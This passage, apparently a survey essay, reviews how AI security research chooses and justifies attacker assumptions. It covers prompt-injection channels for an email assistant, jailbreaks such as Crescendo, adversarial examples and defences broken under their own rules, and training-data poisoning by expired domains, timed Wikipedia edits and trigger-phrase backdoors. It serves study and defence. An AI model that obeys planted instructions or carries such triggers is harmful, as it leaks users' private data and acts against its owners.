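# Attacker-capability assumptions in AI security research: how they are justified and how they age

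## What a threat model says about the attacker

AI security research studies how people attack AI systems and how developers defend them. Nearly every result applies to a particular attacker. A defence may stop a stranger who can only type into a chat window but fail at once against an employee who holds the model's files. Researchers therefore write a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what they can change, and what the system takes as trusted. Two teams can test the same defence, report opposite results and both be right because they assumed different attackers. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that disagreements about whether a defence works are often disagreements about the attacker.

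The attacker in a threat model is hypothetical. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) warn in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, that this attacker may have no bearing on real attackers. Whether it does depends on the application, and papers about models in general are often written without a particular application in mind.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

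Most threat models describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) distinguish knowledge, which is what the attacker can observe, from capability, which is what they can alter. Suppose a company trains a program to spot faulty parts in photographs. A supplier who has seen the training photographs but cannot add to them has knowledge without the matching capability. A contractor who uploads some of the photographs but never sees the rest can alter the training data while knowing little about it. Only the contractor can try poisoning, which means planting material in the training data to change how the program behaves.

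In the broad sense, attacker capability covers what the attacker can read, write or run, as well as their skill, money and number of attempts. Papers tend to leave out the last three. Grosse and colleagues argue for including them, since few people will carry out an attack that costs more than it earns.

Attackers' goals follow an old division in computer security. The attacker may want to stop the system working (availability), make it produce wrong results (integrity) or extract something private (confidentiality). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, adds misuse as a goal for systems that generate text or images. In misuse, the attacker wants the model to do something its owner has tried to prevent. This attacker is a customer of the system and usually uses a jailbreak, an input that gets the model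 to do what its safety training should make it refuse.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

The most common labels for attackers describe their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its outputs, and can calculate which small change to an input will change the output most. A black-box attacker can only send queries and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has some level of access between these two, and the term's meaning has changed over time. Vassilev and colleagues note that in work on classifiers, it might mean knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. For agents, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of an attacker who knows the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the format of the agent's tools.

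Each of these labels covers a range of attackers. Serban and colleagues point out that a black-box attacker may have unlimited queries or a handful, and may see the model's full list of probabilities or only its final answer. Some authors also use the labels loosely. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) attacks a defence in which a second model must repeat a secret key while it reads suspect text; if it doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it. The paper describes its attacker as black-box, but the attacker knows the template of the second model's instruction and lacks only the key. Other authors would call that grey-box. A reader comparing two "black-box" results therefore has to check what each attacker was told.

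### Who can write to what the model reads

An agent is a language model that plans, calls tools and acts on what the tools return. Shahriar and colleagues describe its work as a loop. The agent takes in the user's request and the system prompt, retrieves stored information, reasons, plans, chooses and carries out an action, reads the result, and reviews its own output before repeating the loop. Simple agents skip some stages, and complicated ones repeat them many times within one task.

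Text enters the loop at several points, and all of it ends up in the model's input. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to instructions and data reaching the model together. Databases once had a similar flaw, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by setting the structure of a command before inserting the user's text. Narisetty and colleagues explain that this fix does not work for language models because ordinary language lacks the grammar that separates commands from data in a database language.

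An outsider can place instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. This is called indirect prompt injection, as opposed to direct prompt injection, in which the user types instructions to override those of the application's developer. The scale from white-box to black-box access doesn't describe the outsider well. Someone who emails a person with an AI assistant may not know which model will read the email, and may never query that model or see its output. But they can write to a channel, meaning any route by which text or data reaches the model. A threat model for an agent therefore has to state who can write to each channel.

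Shahriar and colleagues list the capabilities this adds: writing to the agent's memory, publishing content the agent will retrieve, controlling a tool, and sending messages between agents. One attacker can gain several of these. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an attacker who begins as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits for an agent to retrieve it, and uses the agent's resulting actions to gain further access.

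What an attacker can read matters as well as what they can write, because an attacker who sees the effect of one attempt can improve the next. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) grades what the attacker observes. At the lowest grade, they see only the actions that the agent's security monitor allows. At a higher grade, they also see when each step happens, for example by timing the agent's replies. At a still higher grade, they learn which requests the monitor refused, perhaps from an error message.

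### An email assistant, channel by channel

A hypothetical assistant reads a person's mail, drafts replies, looks things up and keeps notes between sessions. It connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that gives each tool a description for the model to read. It also exchanges messages with other people's agents to arrange meetings. The last column of the table applies the trust labels that Narisetty and colleagues call standard in work on prompt injection.

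| Channel | Who can write to it | How an outsider's text gets in | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | Only by breaking into the developer's systems | Trusted |
| User message | The owner of the mailbox | The owner pastes in text from elsewhere | Trusted, with a caveat |
| Inbox | Anyone who has the address | By sending a message | Untrusted |
| Shared files | The owner and anyone with editing rights | By sharing a file or editing one | Untrusted |
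| Tool descriptions | Whoever publishes or maintains the tool | By publishing a tool or tampering with an existing one | Not named, so untrusted by default |
| Tool results | The tool's operator, and the authors of whatever it fetches | By writing a web page or record that the tool returns | Untrusted |
| Memory | The assistant, from earlier sessions | The assistant saves something an outsider wrote | Untrusted |
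| Messages from other agents | Those agents and the people who run them | By running a hostile agent or misleading an honest one | Untrusted |

In the plainest case, the attacker needs only an email address. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an incoming message could induce a model inside an email program to forward private mail to the attacker or send similar messages to everyone in the contact list.

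Other rows are harder to label. The mailbox owner is trustworthy enough, but their message may include paragraphs copied from a website, and the assistant receives all of it as the owner's words. Memory can cause a similar problem weeks later, when a sentence from a stranger's email returns as the assistant's own note. *AttriGuard* (2026) considers a user who asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that other people can edit. An item added by an attacker doesn't conflict with the user's request, because the user asked the agent to do whatever the file said. The paper excludes such cases from what its defence tries to stop.

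Researchers who label something "trusted" also have to specify who trusts it. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), the defender is a developer who has put a secret in the system prompt, and the attacker is the user, who can send any message. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), the user's request is harmless, and the attacker writes the retrieved content and the tool outputs. Both papers measure prompt injection, but a good score on one is weak evidence about the other because the hostile text arrives through a different channel in the table.

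### Grounds for choosing an attacker

Authors who assume the worst case draw on a tradition that began with military telegraphs. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a cipher, one of which was that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". A key is a good thing to keep secret because it is small and easy to replace.

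*SecInfer* (2025) applies this principle to a defence against prompt injection, assuming the attacker has the model's parameters and knows the defence fully. But the principle lets a cryptographer keep one secret, the key, and many AI defences have no equivalent. The secret-repeating detector described above is an exception, since it draws a fresh key for each check. A system prompt is a poor substitute for a key. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat it as configuration that users may recover, so it should not contain passwords.

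Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what the enemy knows, and a century later Dolev and Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983) set out what the enemy can do on a network. Their "saboteur" can obtain, alter or replace any message in transit, and is also a legitimate user who can start and receive conversations.

1. A sends B the triple (A, E_B(M), B), which gives the sender, the encrypted text and the receiver.
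2. The protocol has B confirm by sending M back, encrypted for the sender: (B, E_A(M), A).
3. A saboteur Z intercepts the first message, replaces A's name with their own and sends B (Z, E_B(M), B).
4. B follows the rules and answers (B, E_Z(M), Z), which Z can decrypt.

The saboteur, Z, reads the message M without breaking the cipher. Encrypting the sender's name together with M fixes the flaw, and Dolev and Yao proved the repaired protocol secure against anything the saboteur might do. Adding another layer of encryption to the repaired protocol makes it breakable again. Dolev and Yao called their definition of security conservative because some of these attacks require a victim to start a conversation, which may never happen.

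A worst-case attacker is a suitable assumption for testing a defence, because a system that withstands someone with every listed power also withstands anyone with fewer of them. But an attack that needs all those powers is weak evidence of how often a deployed system will fail. *AttriGuard*, for example, tests against an attacker who knows the user's task and the whole defence and can watch the agent at work. It calls this attacker unlikely in practice and keeps it as a stress test alongside a more limited "realistic" attacker.

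A worst-case attacker is also the worst only in the ways its author considered. Dolev and Yao assumed unbreakable encryption and asked whether the saboteur could learn the message M. They had no reason to ask what M might do to its reader. But a correctly encrypted email from a genuine sender can still carry an instruction that an assistant obeys. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) therefore keeps the network attacker for its study of MCP and other agent protocols and adds three powers: planting instructions in tool outputs, forging the declarations in which tools and agents state what they can do, and passing on more authority than an agent received. Protection of messages in transit was the only layer it judged complete in all four protocols it compared. The attacker in *SecInfer* is also limited. It knows everything but can write only to the data the model processes, on the ground that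 developers control the rest, a claim that needs evidence from deployments.

Field evidence is rarer. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who build AI systems and compared the access outsiders have in practice with the access that research papers assume. Every kind of attack they considered was possible somewhere, though papers often assumed too much access. A survey like this can show whether the assumed access was common at the time, but it cannot rule an attacker out. It also offers little guidance on the email assistant, because the recruiters did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT.

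Many authors rely on precedent instead. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* adopts a threat model "aligned with prior works". *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) justifies its mixture of honest, curious and malicious participants as consistent with established frameworks. Following precedent makes results comparable, which is valuable because each team could otherwise pick an attacker that its own defence happens to stop. But it adds no evidence that the attacker is realistic, since later papers may be repeating a guess made in the first.

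Convenience shapes many threat models, though researchers seldom give it as a reason. Serban and colleagues openly say they kept to object recognition because most publications did and because the examples are easier to illustrate. Images also suit the mathematics, since an attacker can change a pixel, but not a word, by a tiny amount. In the study of system-prompt secrets, the attack succeeds when an exact planted string appears in the model's reply, which a program can check thousands of times. The study leaves out personal data and real credentials, and a model that revealed the substance of a secret in other words would pass the test. Convenient attackers are useful for comparing models under fixed conditions, but choosing them does not show who is likely to attack.

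### How an assumption ages

A threat model can be accurate when it is written and wrong a few years later. One cause is that outsiders gain access to a channel that was trusted. Developers of large models now commonly scrape training data from a wide range of public sources, so strangers can write to the training data, which a curated dataset would have prevented. The email assistant can change in the same way when its owner connects a new tool or turns on memory. A defence tested on the old channels has then not been tested on the new one.

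Attackers can also lose access over time. Vassilev and colleagues note that a model's provider can hide the probabilities behind each answer, remove settings that control how the model generates text, and cap the number of queries. An attack that depended on the lost access stops working, even if the model is no harder to fool. A threat model that still assumes this access makes the attacker too strong, whereas one that predates a newly opened channel makes the attacker too weak. Attackers can sometimes partly get around the restrictions by developing inputs on a model with public weights, because some of those inputs also succeed against a closed model.

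The third change is in the effort and skill an attack takes, which can fall even when the system under attack stays the same. Vassilev and colleagues describe jailbreaks in which one model writes the attempts, a second receives them and a third judges the results, with no person needed to refine them. They also cite Crescendo, a technique that leads a model towards a forbidden answer over several harmless-looking turns. The messages were first written by hand, and its inventors then had another language model write them. In the 2026 study of system-prompt secrets, an AI carried out the attacks under a human researcher's direction. Its threat model still describes the attacker as "a user who can send arbitrary messages", which a few years earlier would have meant a person typing them.

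## 2004 to 2024: attackers on classifiers, and the first checks against practice

Research on attacks against machine learning was nearly 20 years old when Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed it in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Some of the earliest work was on spam filters. A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, here spam and legitimate mail. Researchers could easily describe the attackers because real ones already existed. Spammers want to make money and can write almost anything that still delivers their advertisement.

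Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point to a paper by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley as a good use of knowledge about what attackers actually do. Those researchers noticed that spammers were misspelling the words filters looked for, and they built a filter that could cope with misspellings. Spammers could still beat it in other ways, but it stopped a technique they were using at the time.

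*Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes real spammers with ample funding, full-time skilled staff, stolen accounts and worldwide networks of hijacked computers. They lacked inside knowledge of the classifier. Most later papers on image classifiers assume an attacker who knows every detail of the model, but don't state the attacker's budget, staff or accounts.

### The norm-bounded attacker

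In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of pictures that a leading image classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier gave the new pictures different labels, although people typically could not tell them from the originals. Inputs that an attacker designs to cause a mistake became known as adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues note that the 2013 work had no security purpose, and that the research following it mostly developed separately from the older work on spam and malware.

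These papers soon shared a formal attacker. Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, let y be its correct label, and let f be the classifier. The attacker receives x, which they did not choose, and looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, where ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the rules allow. One common norm is the biggest change to any single number in the image. Another is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a third is the count of numbers changed. Under the first, a typical limit is 0.031, or 8/256, which lets the attacker make every pixel very slightly lighter or darker. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong label.

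To find the perturbation d, an attacker with the model's weights usually follows the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Researchers then report how often the classifier is still right on the altered images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2014 that such small changes work because neural networks behave in a largely linear way. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the worst direction, the total shifts by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so if the weights average 0.01 in size, moving each input by just 0.031 in this way shifts the total by about 0.95.

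The same three researchers limited d for a practical reason. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the three meant this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder ones. A small enough change can't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so the altered picture keeps its label, and a program can score a defence on thousands of images without anyone checking them again. Many later authors gave a security reason instead, that the attacker needs to avoid notice. Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences.

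Researchers also gave this attacker the weights, partly because a defence that survives a white-box attacker should survive weaker ones, and partly because keeping the weights secret offers little protection when adversarial examples made on another model also work. Some real attackers do have the weights. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that 41% of the machine-learning mobile apps it covered did nothing to protect their models.

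### Breaking defences under their own rules

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed the value of assuming a strong attacker. It examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers had claimed, without mathematical proof, that the defences withstood white-box attacks.

Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. These defences left the classifier's mistakes in place but made the gradient useless for finding them. Some inserted a step with no usable gradient, and others added randomness or such long chains of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became too large to use. Athalye and colleagues found substitutes for the unusable gradients. They kept to the limits in each original paper, which gave the attacker full access to the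 network and the defence but no advance knowledge of its random choices. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The table gives four of the results on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding pixel values, plus training on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
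| Transforming the image before classifying it | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| "Purifying" the image with a second model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The random-resizing defence shows how a weak test can look strong. The paper that proposed it dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. That attack would have accounted for many more of the possible random choices than the paper's own tests did. Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind.

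The first row also contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples developed on a different model cut that defence's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack in the original evaluation cut it only to 80%. A white-box attacker could have used the other model's examples, so the white-box attack must have been a poor one. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern hardness inversion and treat it as evidence of an incomplete evaluation.

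Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for one approach. Madry and colleagues had trained their classifier to label adversarial examples correctly, and under attack it still got 47% of the CIFAR-10 images right at the 0.031 perturbation limit.

These results hold whether or not anyone would attack a real product this way, because the papers made claims about a specified attacker and most of those claims were wrong. By Gilmer and colleagues' count, the study and two earlier papers by Carlini and Wagner together identified 18 overstated defences.

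Athalye and colleagues proposed that future threat models should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and query the model, and should not artificially cap the attacker's computing power. They also asked for adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the completed defence.

### The case against the bound

Gilmer and colleagues were asking about something else, namely who would be bound by these rules. They looked at what attackers can submit in situations that exist or plausibly could:

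- Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or put a large border around it. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with obvious changes.
- A person on a list of banned visitors can wear any disguise that guards would take for an ordinary face.
- Spammers and malware authors can build their inputs from scratch, provided that the advertisement gets through or the program still works.
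- A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything at all.

They then looked for a real product where the attacker would have to start from a given input and make a change that nobody could detect, but they didn't find a compelling example. A change that is hard to notice often helps an attacker, but an attacker who can't make one will usually make a bigger change or start from a different input.

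The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it counts as a large change under every norm. Two altered pictures at the same distance from the original can look completely different from each other.

The examples that papers used to motivate the rules were also weak. The most common was a stop sign altered subtly so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Likewise, a forger trying to make a bank overpay on a cheque gains little from fooling only the machine that reads it, because a bank teller who compares the image with the transaction will reverse the payment.

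Their sharpest objection concerns an attacker who submits ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed made such mistakes more common. If a defence raises the error rate on ordinary images from 5% to 10%, this attacker needs 10 attempts on average instead of 20.

They also ran a small experiment on Madry and colleagues' classifier for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within its limit. Changing only the background reduced its accuracy to zero while leaving every digit readable. Drawing a randomly placed line across the picture also caused errors, after a median of six queries and without access to the model's weights. The classifier's makers had never claimed to stop such changes, so the experiment does not refute them, but it shows that robustness within the limit gives little protection against an attacker who only has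 to keep the digit readable.

Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to set the toy problem, co-wrote the paper but disagreed with part of it. In his view, the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. Small-norm examples are dangerous for all three reasons. He proposed choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison he cites, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

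Goodfellow's proposal made much of the disagreement measurable, but few people had the measurements. Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) said it was still unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed vision systems.

### What attackers did to deployed systems

Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta or the security firm Norton, had better access to such systems. Their first case study describes Facebook's four layers of defence against spam, which check in turn whether a script is behind the post, whether the account is fake or stolen, whether it behaves like a spammer's, and whether the content breaks the rules. Academic papers typically attack a content classifier like the one in the last layer.

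A blocked spammer generally can't tell which layer caught them, and may get different responses to the same post. The first layer also cuts off anyone who sends many automated queries in a short time. The usual black-box attacker, who submits an input, reads the answer and tries again, would struggle to send enough queries or get clear answers. The account includes no figures for how often spammers get through.

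The second case study looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A commercial detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022 and was unsure about 9,174 of them. The researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The other pages they went through were unlike anything in the detector's training data.

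The 100 pages used simple tricks, often several at once: 25 changed the styling of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 cropped the image. Phishers had used such methods for decades. The researchers found no evidence that the attackers had used gradients, but could not rule it out, since a finished page doesn't show how it was designed. In the slides for their conference talk, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The finding is also limited because the pages were chosen from those the detector classified with low confidence, which would exclude any attack that made it misclassify a page with high confidence.

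The third case was a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Contestants could see each detector's score but not how the detector worked. Four teams succeeded on every page.

| Final place | Queries | Days from the start to the last submission |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 |
| Third | 608 | 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Not stated |

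Research papers often measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries, and the winners used the fewest. But their attack took two specialists until the last day of the contest, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished a month earlier. The winners had been waiting to see what others did, so 42 days overstates how much they worked. They had first planned to build a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries but perhaps less human effort, and dropped the plan because the contest rewarded low query counts.

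The review of research covered four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of 1,549 papers, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them, and the researchers compared these with what they had seen in industry:

- 89% considered only deep learning, although companies also use simpler methods.
- 63% tested on images, and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion.
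- Nearly 80% attacked a model on its own, without the other components that would surround it in a product.
- 20% experimented on real systems, and none of those systems was of the kind whose workings are hidden from ordinary users, as Facebook's spam defences are.
- 27% did not mention cost at all. Only three papers put a dollar figure on an attack, and none counted human labour.

Apruzzese and colleagues could not produce a similar count for what attackers knew, and they declined to draw any trend, because papers described knowledge and access too inconsistently.

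Security companies had their own reasons for paying little attention to adversarial examples. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, said in 2022 that the expense of such an attack lay in engineering a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, rather than in the calculation. He also asked why his company should prioritise this threat when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detectors.

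### What access outsiders have

These case studies cover a handful of systems. The broader practitioner survey by Grosse and colleagues compared the access outsiders have to respondents' own AI projects with the access that six standard attacks need. Two of the attacks, poisoning and backdoors, tamper with training. Poisoning here means lowering a model's accuracy, while in a backdoor attack a hidden trigger makes the model give a chosen answer. The other four are evasion (the adversarial examples described above), copying a model, finding out whether a particular record was in the training data, and inferring general properties of that data.

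About a third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders send queries and see the results, and a quarter (25.1%) gave them no access. Only 7.7% made the model public, and only 6.6% made the training data public. White-box evasion was possible for 4.1% of respondents, and evasion without access to the model was possible for 34.6%.

The researchers also compared the number of queries that projects allowed with the number that published attacks needed.

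| Queries | Practitioners allowing this many | Black-box evasion papers needing this many | Model-copying papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | About 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | About 15.5% | – | – |

Most papers fall in the middle rows and most practitioners in the outer ones. The mismatch is a little smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works where queries are unlimited. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack needing at least 100 queries could run against about 29% of the projects. Half the respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries or none, which is the larger problem for these attacks. Operators can also change their limits, so the researchers advise against relying on them.

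Assumptions about training data were further from practice. In a review that Grosse and colleagues drew on, 13 of 16 poisoning papers let the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three allowed more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 assumed the same 10% to 30% range. The survey used the share of data from public sources as a rough guide to how much a stranger might alter. Of the respondents, 30.3% used no public data, 20.4% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources, and at most 10.7% fell in the range that most papers assumed.

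Even this comparison may make the papers' assumptions look more realistic than they are, because a project that takes half its data from the web is unlikely to have one attacker controlling all of that half. However, 48.1% of respondents adapted models that someone else had trained, and an attacker could have tampered with those models before the respondents received them. Later work on language models measures poisoning by the number of planted documents instead of their share of the data, so the survey's percentages are a poor guide to those systems.

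The figures describe the access known to practitioners, mostly in Europe and North America, in mid-2023. They leave out break-ins and accidental leaks, and Grosse and colleagues accept that the real exposure may be higher. Respondents who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders less access. The researchers suggest that access may depend on the business model or the type of application.

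### Combinations that nobody studied

Papers could also overlook ordinary attackers. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by the access each one assumed: whether the attacker could query the target, how much of the target's output the attacker saw, how much data the attacker started with, and how closely that data resembled the target's training data. Of the 24 resulting combinations, 12 had no published attack.

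Some of the combinations that no paper in the survey considered are among the most likely in practice. An attacker can easily collect many roughly similar images from the internet, but no paper considered an attacker with plenty of data that matched the target's only partly or not at all. Far more papers assumed that the attacker had data just like the target's, or a ready-made model trained on such data, which is harder to get when the training set is private.

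Commercial services often return scores for only the few most likely labels. Only one attack was designed for that situation, while dozens assumed the attacker would see every score or none.

Suya and colleagues tested whether existing methods would fill this last gap. They adapted a strong attack, built for full lists of scores, to a service that reveals only the top label and its score. With up to 100,000 queries, it did much better than the only existing attack for this kind of access. But an older method that uses only the label mostly beat both. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the result reflects the lack of research on this kind of access more than its danger. It resembles the hardness inversion that revealed weak tests of defences, except that here the attacks were weak.

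### Worst-case and realistic attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues call it appropriate for research to assume the worst case, an attacker with perfect knowledge, and most of the defence papers they reviewed did so. But they complain that reviewers might reject a defence merely because it addressed a weaker attacker, even if that attacker was more likely.

An anonymous reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper responded by distinguishing defences that hold against anyone who can only send queries from those that work only because attackers haven't yet found out what the defence does. An operator can limit attackers to queries by keeping the weights on its own servers, but the second type of defence relies on the kind of secrecy that Kerckhoffs's principle rules out. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted the point but maintained that evaluations against attackers with limited knowledge were still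 worth publishing.

The two sides disagreed more about the time and effort an attack takes. Athalye and colleagues hold that a defence is no more robust if it makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. Apruzzese and colleagues hold that the whole purpose of security is to raise the attacker's costs. Both can be right, since nine extra seconds won't stop an attacker, but a defence that takes two specialists weeks to beat may well send a phisher to another target. A paper that reports only queries or computing time can't show whether a defence adds a trivial delay or weeks of skilled work.

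Evidence about current attackers doesn't show what they would do if their methods stopped working. Phishers who succeed by blurring a logo, for example, have no reason to try anything harder. A worst-case test can show in advance which weakness they might exploit next, but not whether they will.

The argument has continued in work on malware and network intrusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that detect network intruders, because outsiders can neither see the model nor freely query it. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there are no known cases, and adds no new search for such attackers.

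*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection by considering an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, without using gradients. That attacker needs less mathematics but still has to score a great many candidates, either on the target or on a model that behaves like it.

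## Control of training data: from a share to a number of documents

Phishers and malware authors attack a finished model, but someone who poisons training data has to act while the developer is still collecting it. Papers on poisoning long described attackers by the share of the training set they control, which is k/N for an attacker who wrote k of the N examples. Most papers on classifiers assumed a share of 10% to 30%, which rarely matched the projects in Grosse and colleagues' survey.

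Such shares are hard to justify for a company's private data. If a manufacturer trains a fault detector on photographs from its own production line, an attacker would have to work there or break in to supply a tenth of them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) cite dozens of papers that study the effects of modifying a dataset but simply presume the attacker can do so. They suggest that this gap may help explain why they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

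### Writing to the open web

Strangers can reach scraped web data far more easily. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) notes that anyone can post anonymously on sources such as GitHub and Reddit. But an attacker's content still has to be on the pages a developer collects when the developer collects them. Carlini and colleagues found two ways to achieve this with little money or skill and no inside knowledge.

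An attacker can poison training data by buying expired domain names. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images later. If a domain has expired in the meantime, its new owner can serve different images. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues replaced far fewer, 1,000 images (0.00025%), in their own copy and trained a model on it. Their attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also bought a few expired domains from each of ten collections and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

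An attacker can also time edits to Wikipedia so that they end up in training data. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and the snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it minutes later. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, although bans and limits on editing speed would probably lower the figure.

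The researchers searched two image collections for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose, and found no malicious case. Six collections have since added hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader reject any image that has changed. This check also rejects usable images, because harmless changes such as resizing alter the fingerprint. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes.

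### A thousandth of the corpus

Carlini and colleagues showed that strangers can add content to web-scale datasets, but not how much they must add to change a language model. Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, mostly scraped from the web. In post-training, the developer uses a much smaller and usually curated set of examples to turn the model into an assistant.

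In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) still measured the attacker's control as a share of the training data, but assumed only 0.1% of pretraining tokens (words or pieces of words). They tried to plant four behaviours in models of up to 7 billion parameters, then post-trained the models on clean data. Three behaviours persisted: producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, repeating a private prompt after a trigger phrase, and favouring a chosen product or false claim. The fourth, obeying harmful requests after a trigger phrase, did not. The gibberish attack still worked at 0.001% of tokens.

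Even 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens, and to keep the same share, the attacker would have to write more each time developers enlarged the corpus. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results cannot show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters.

### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models got more text. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random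 in each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack counted as a success if it raised the output's perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, by more than 50. It failed with 100 documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet had a similar effect on both.

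The gap between a fixed share and a fixed number widens as the corpus grows:

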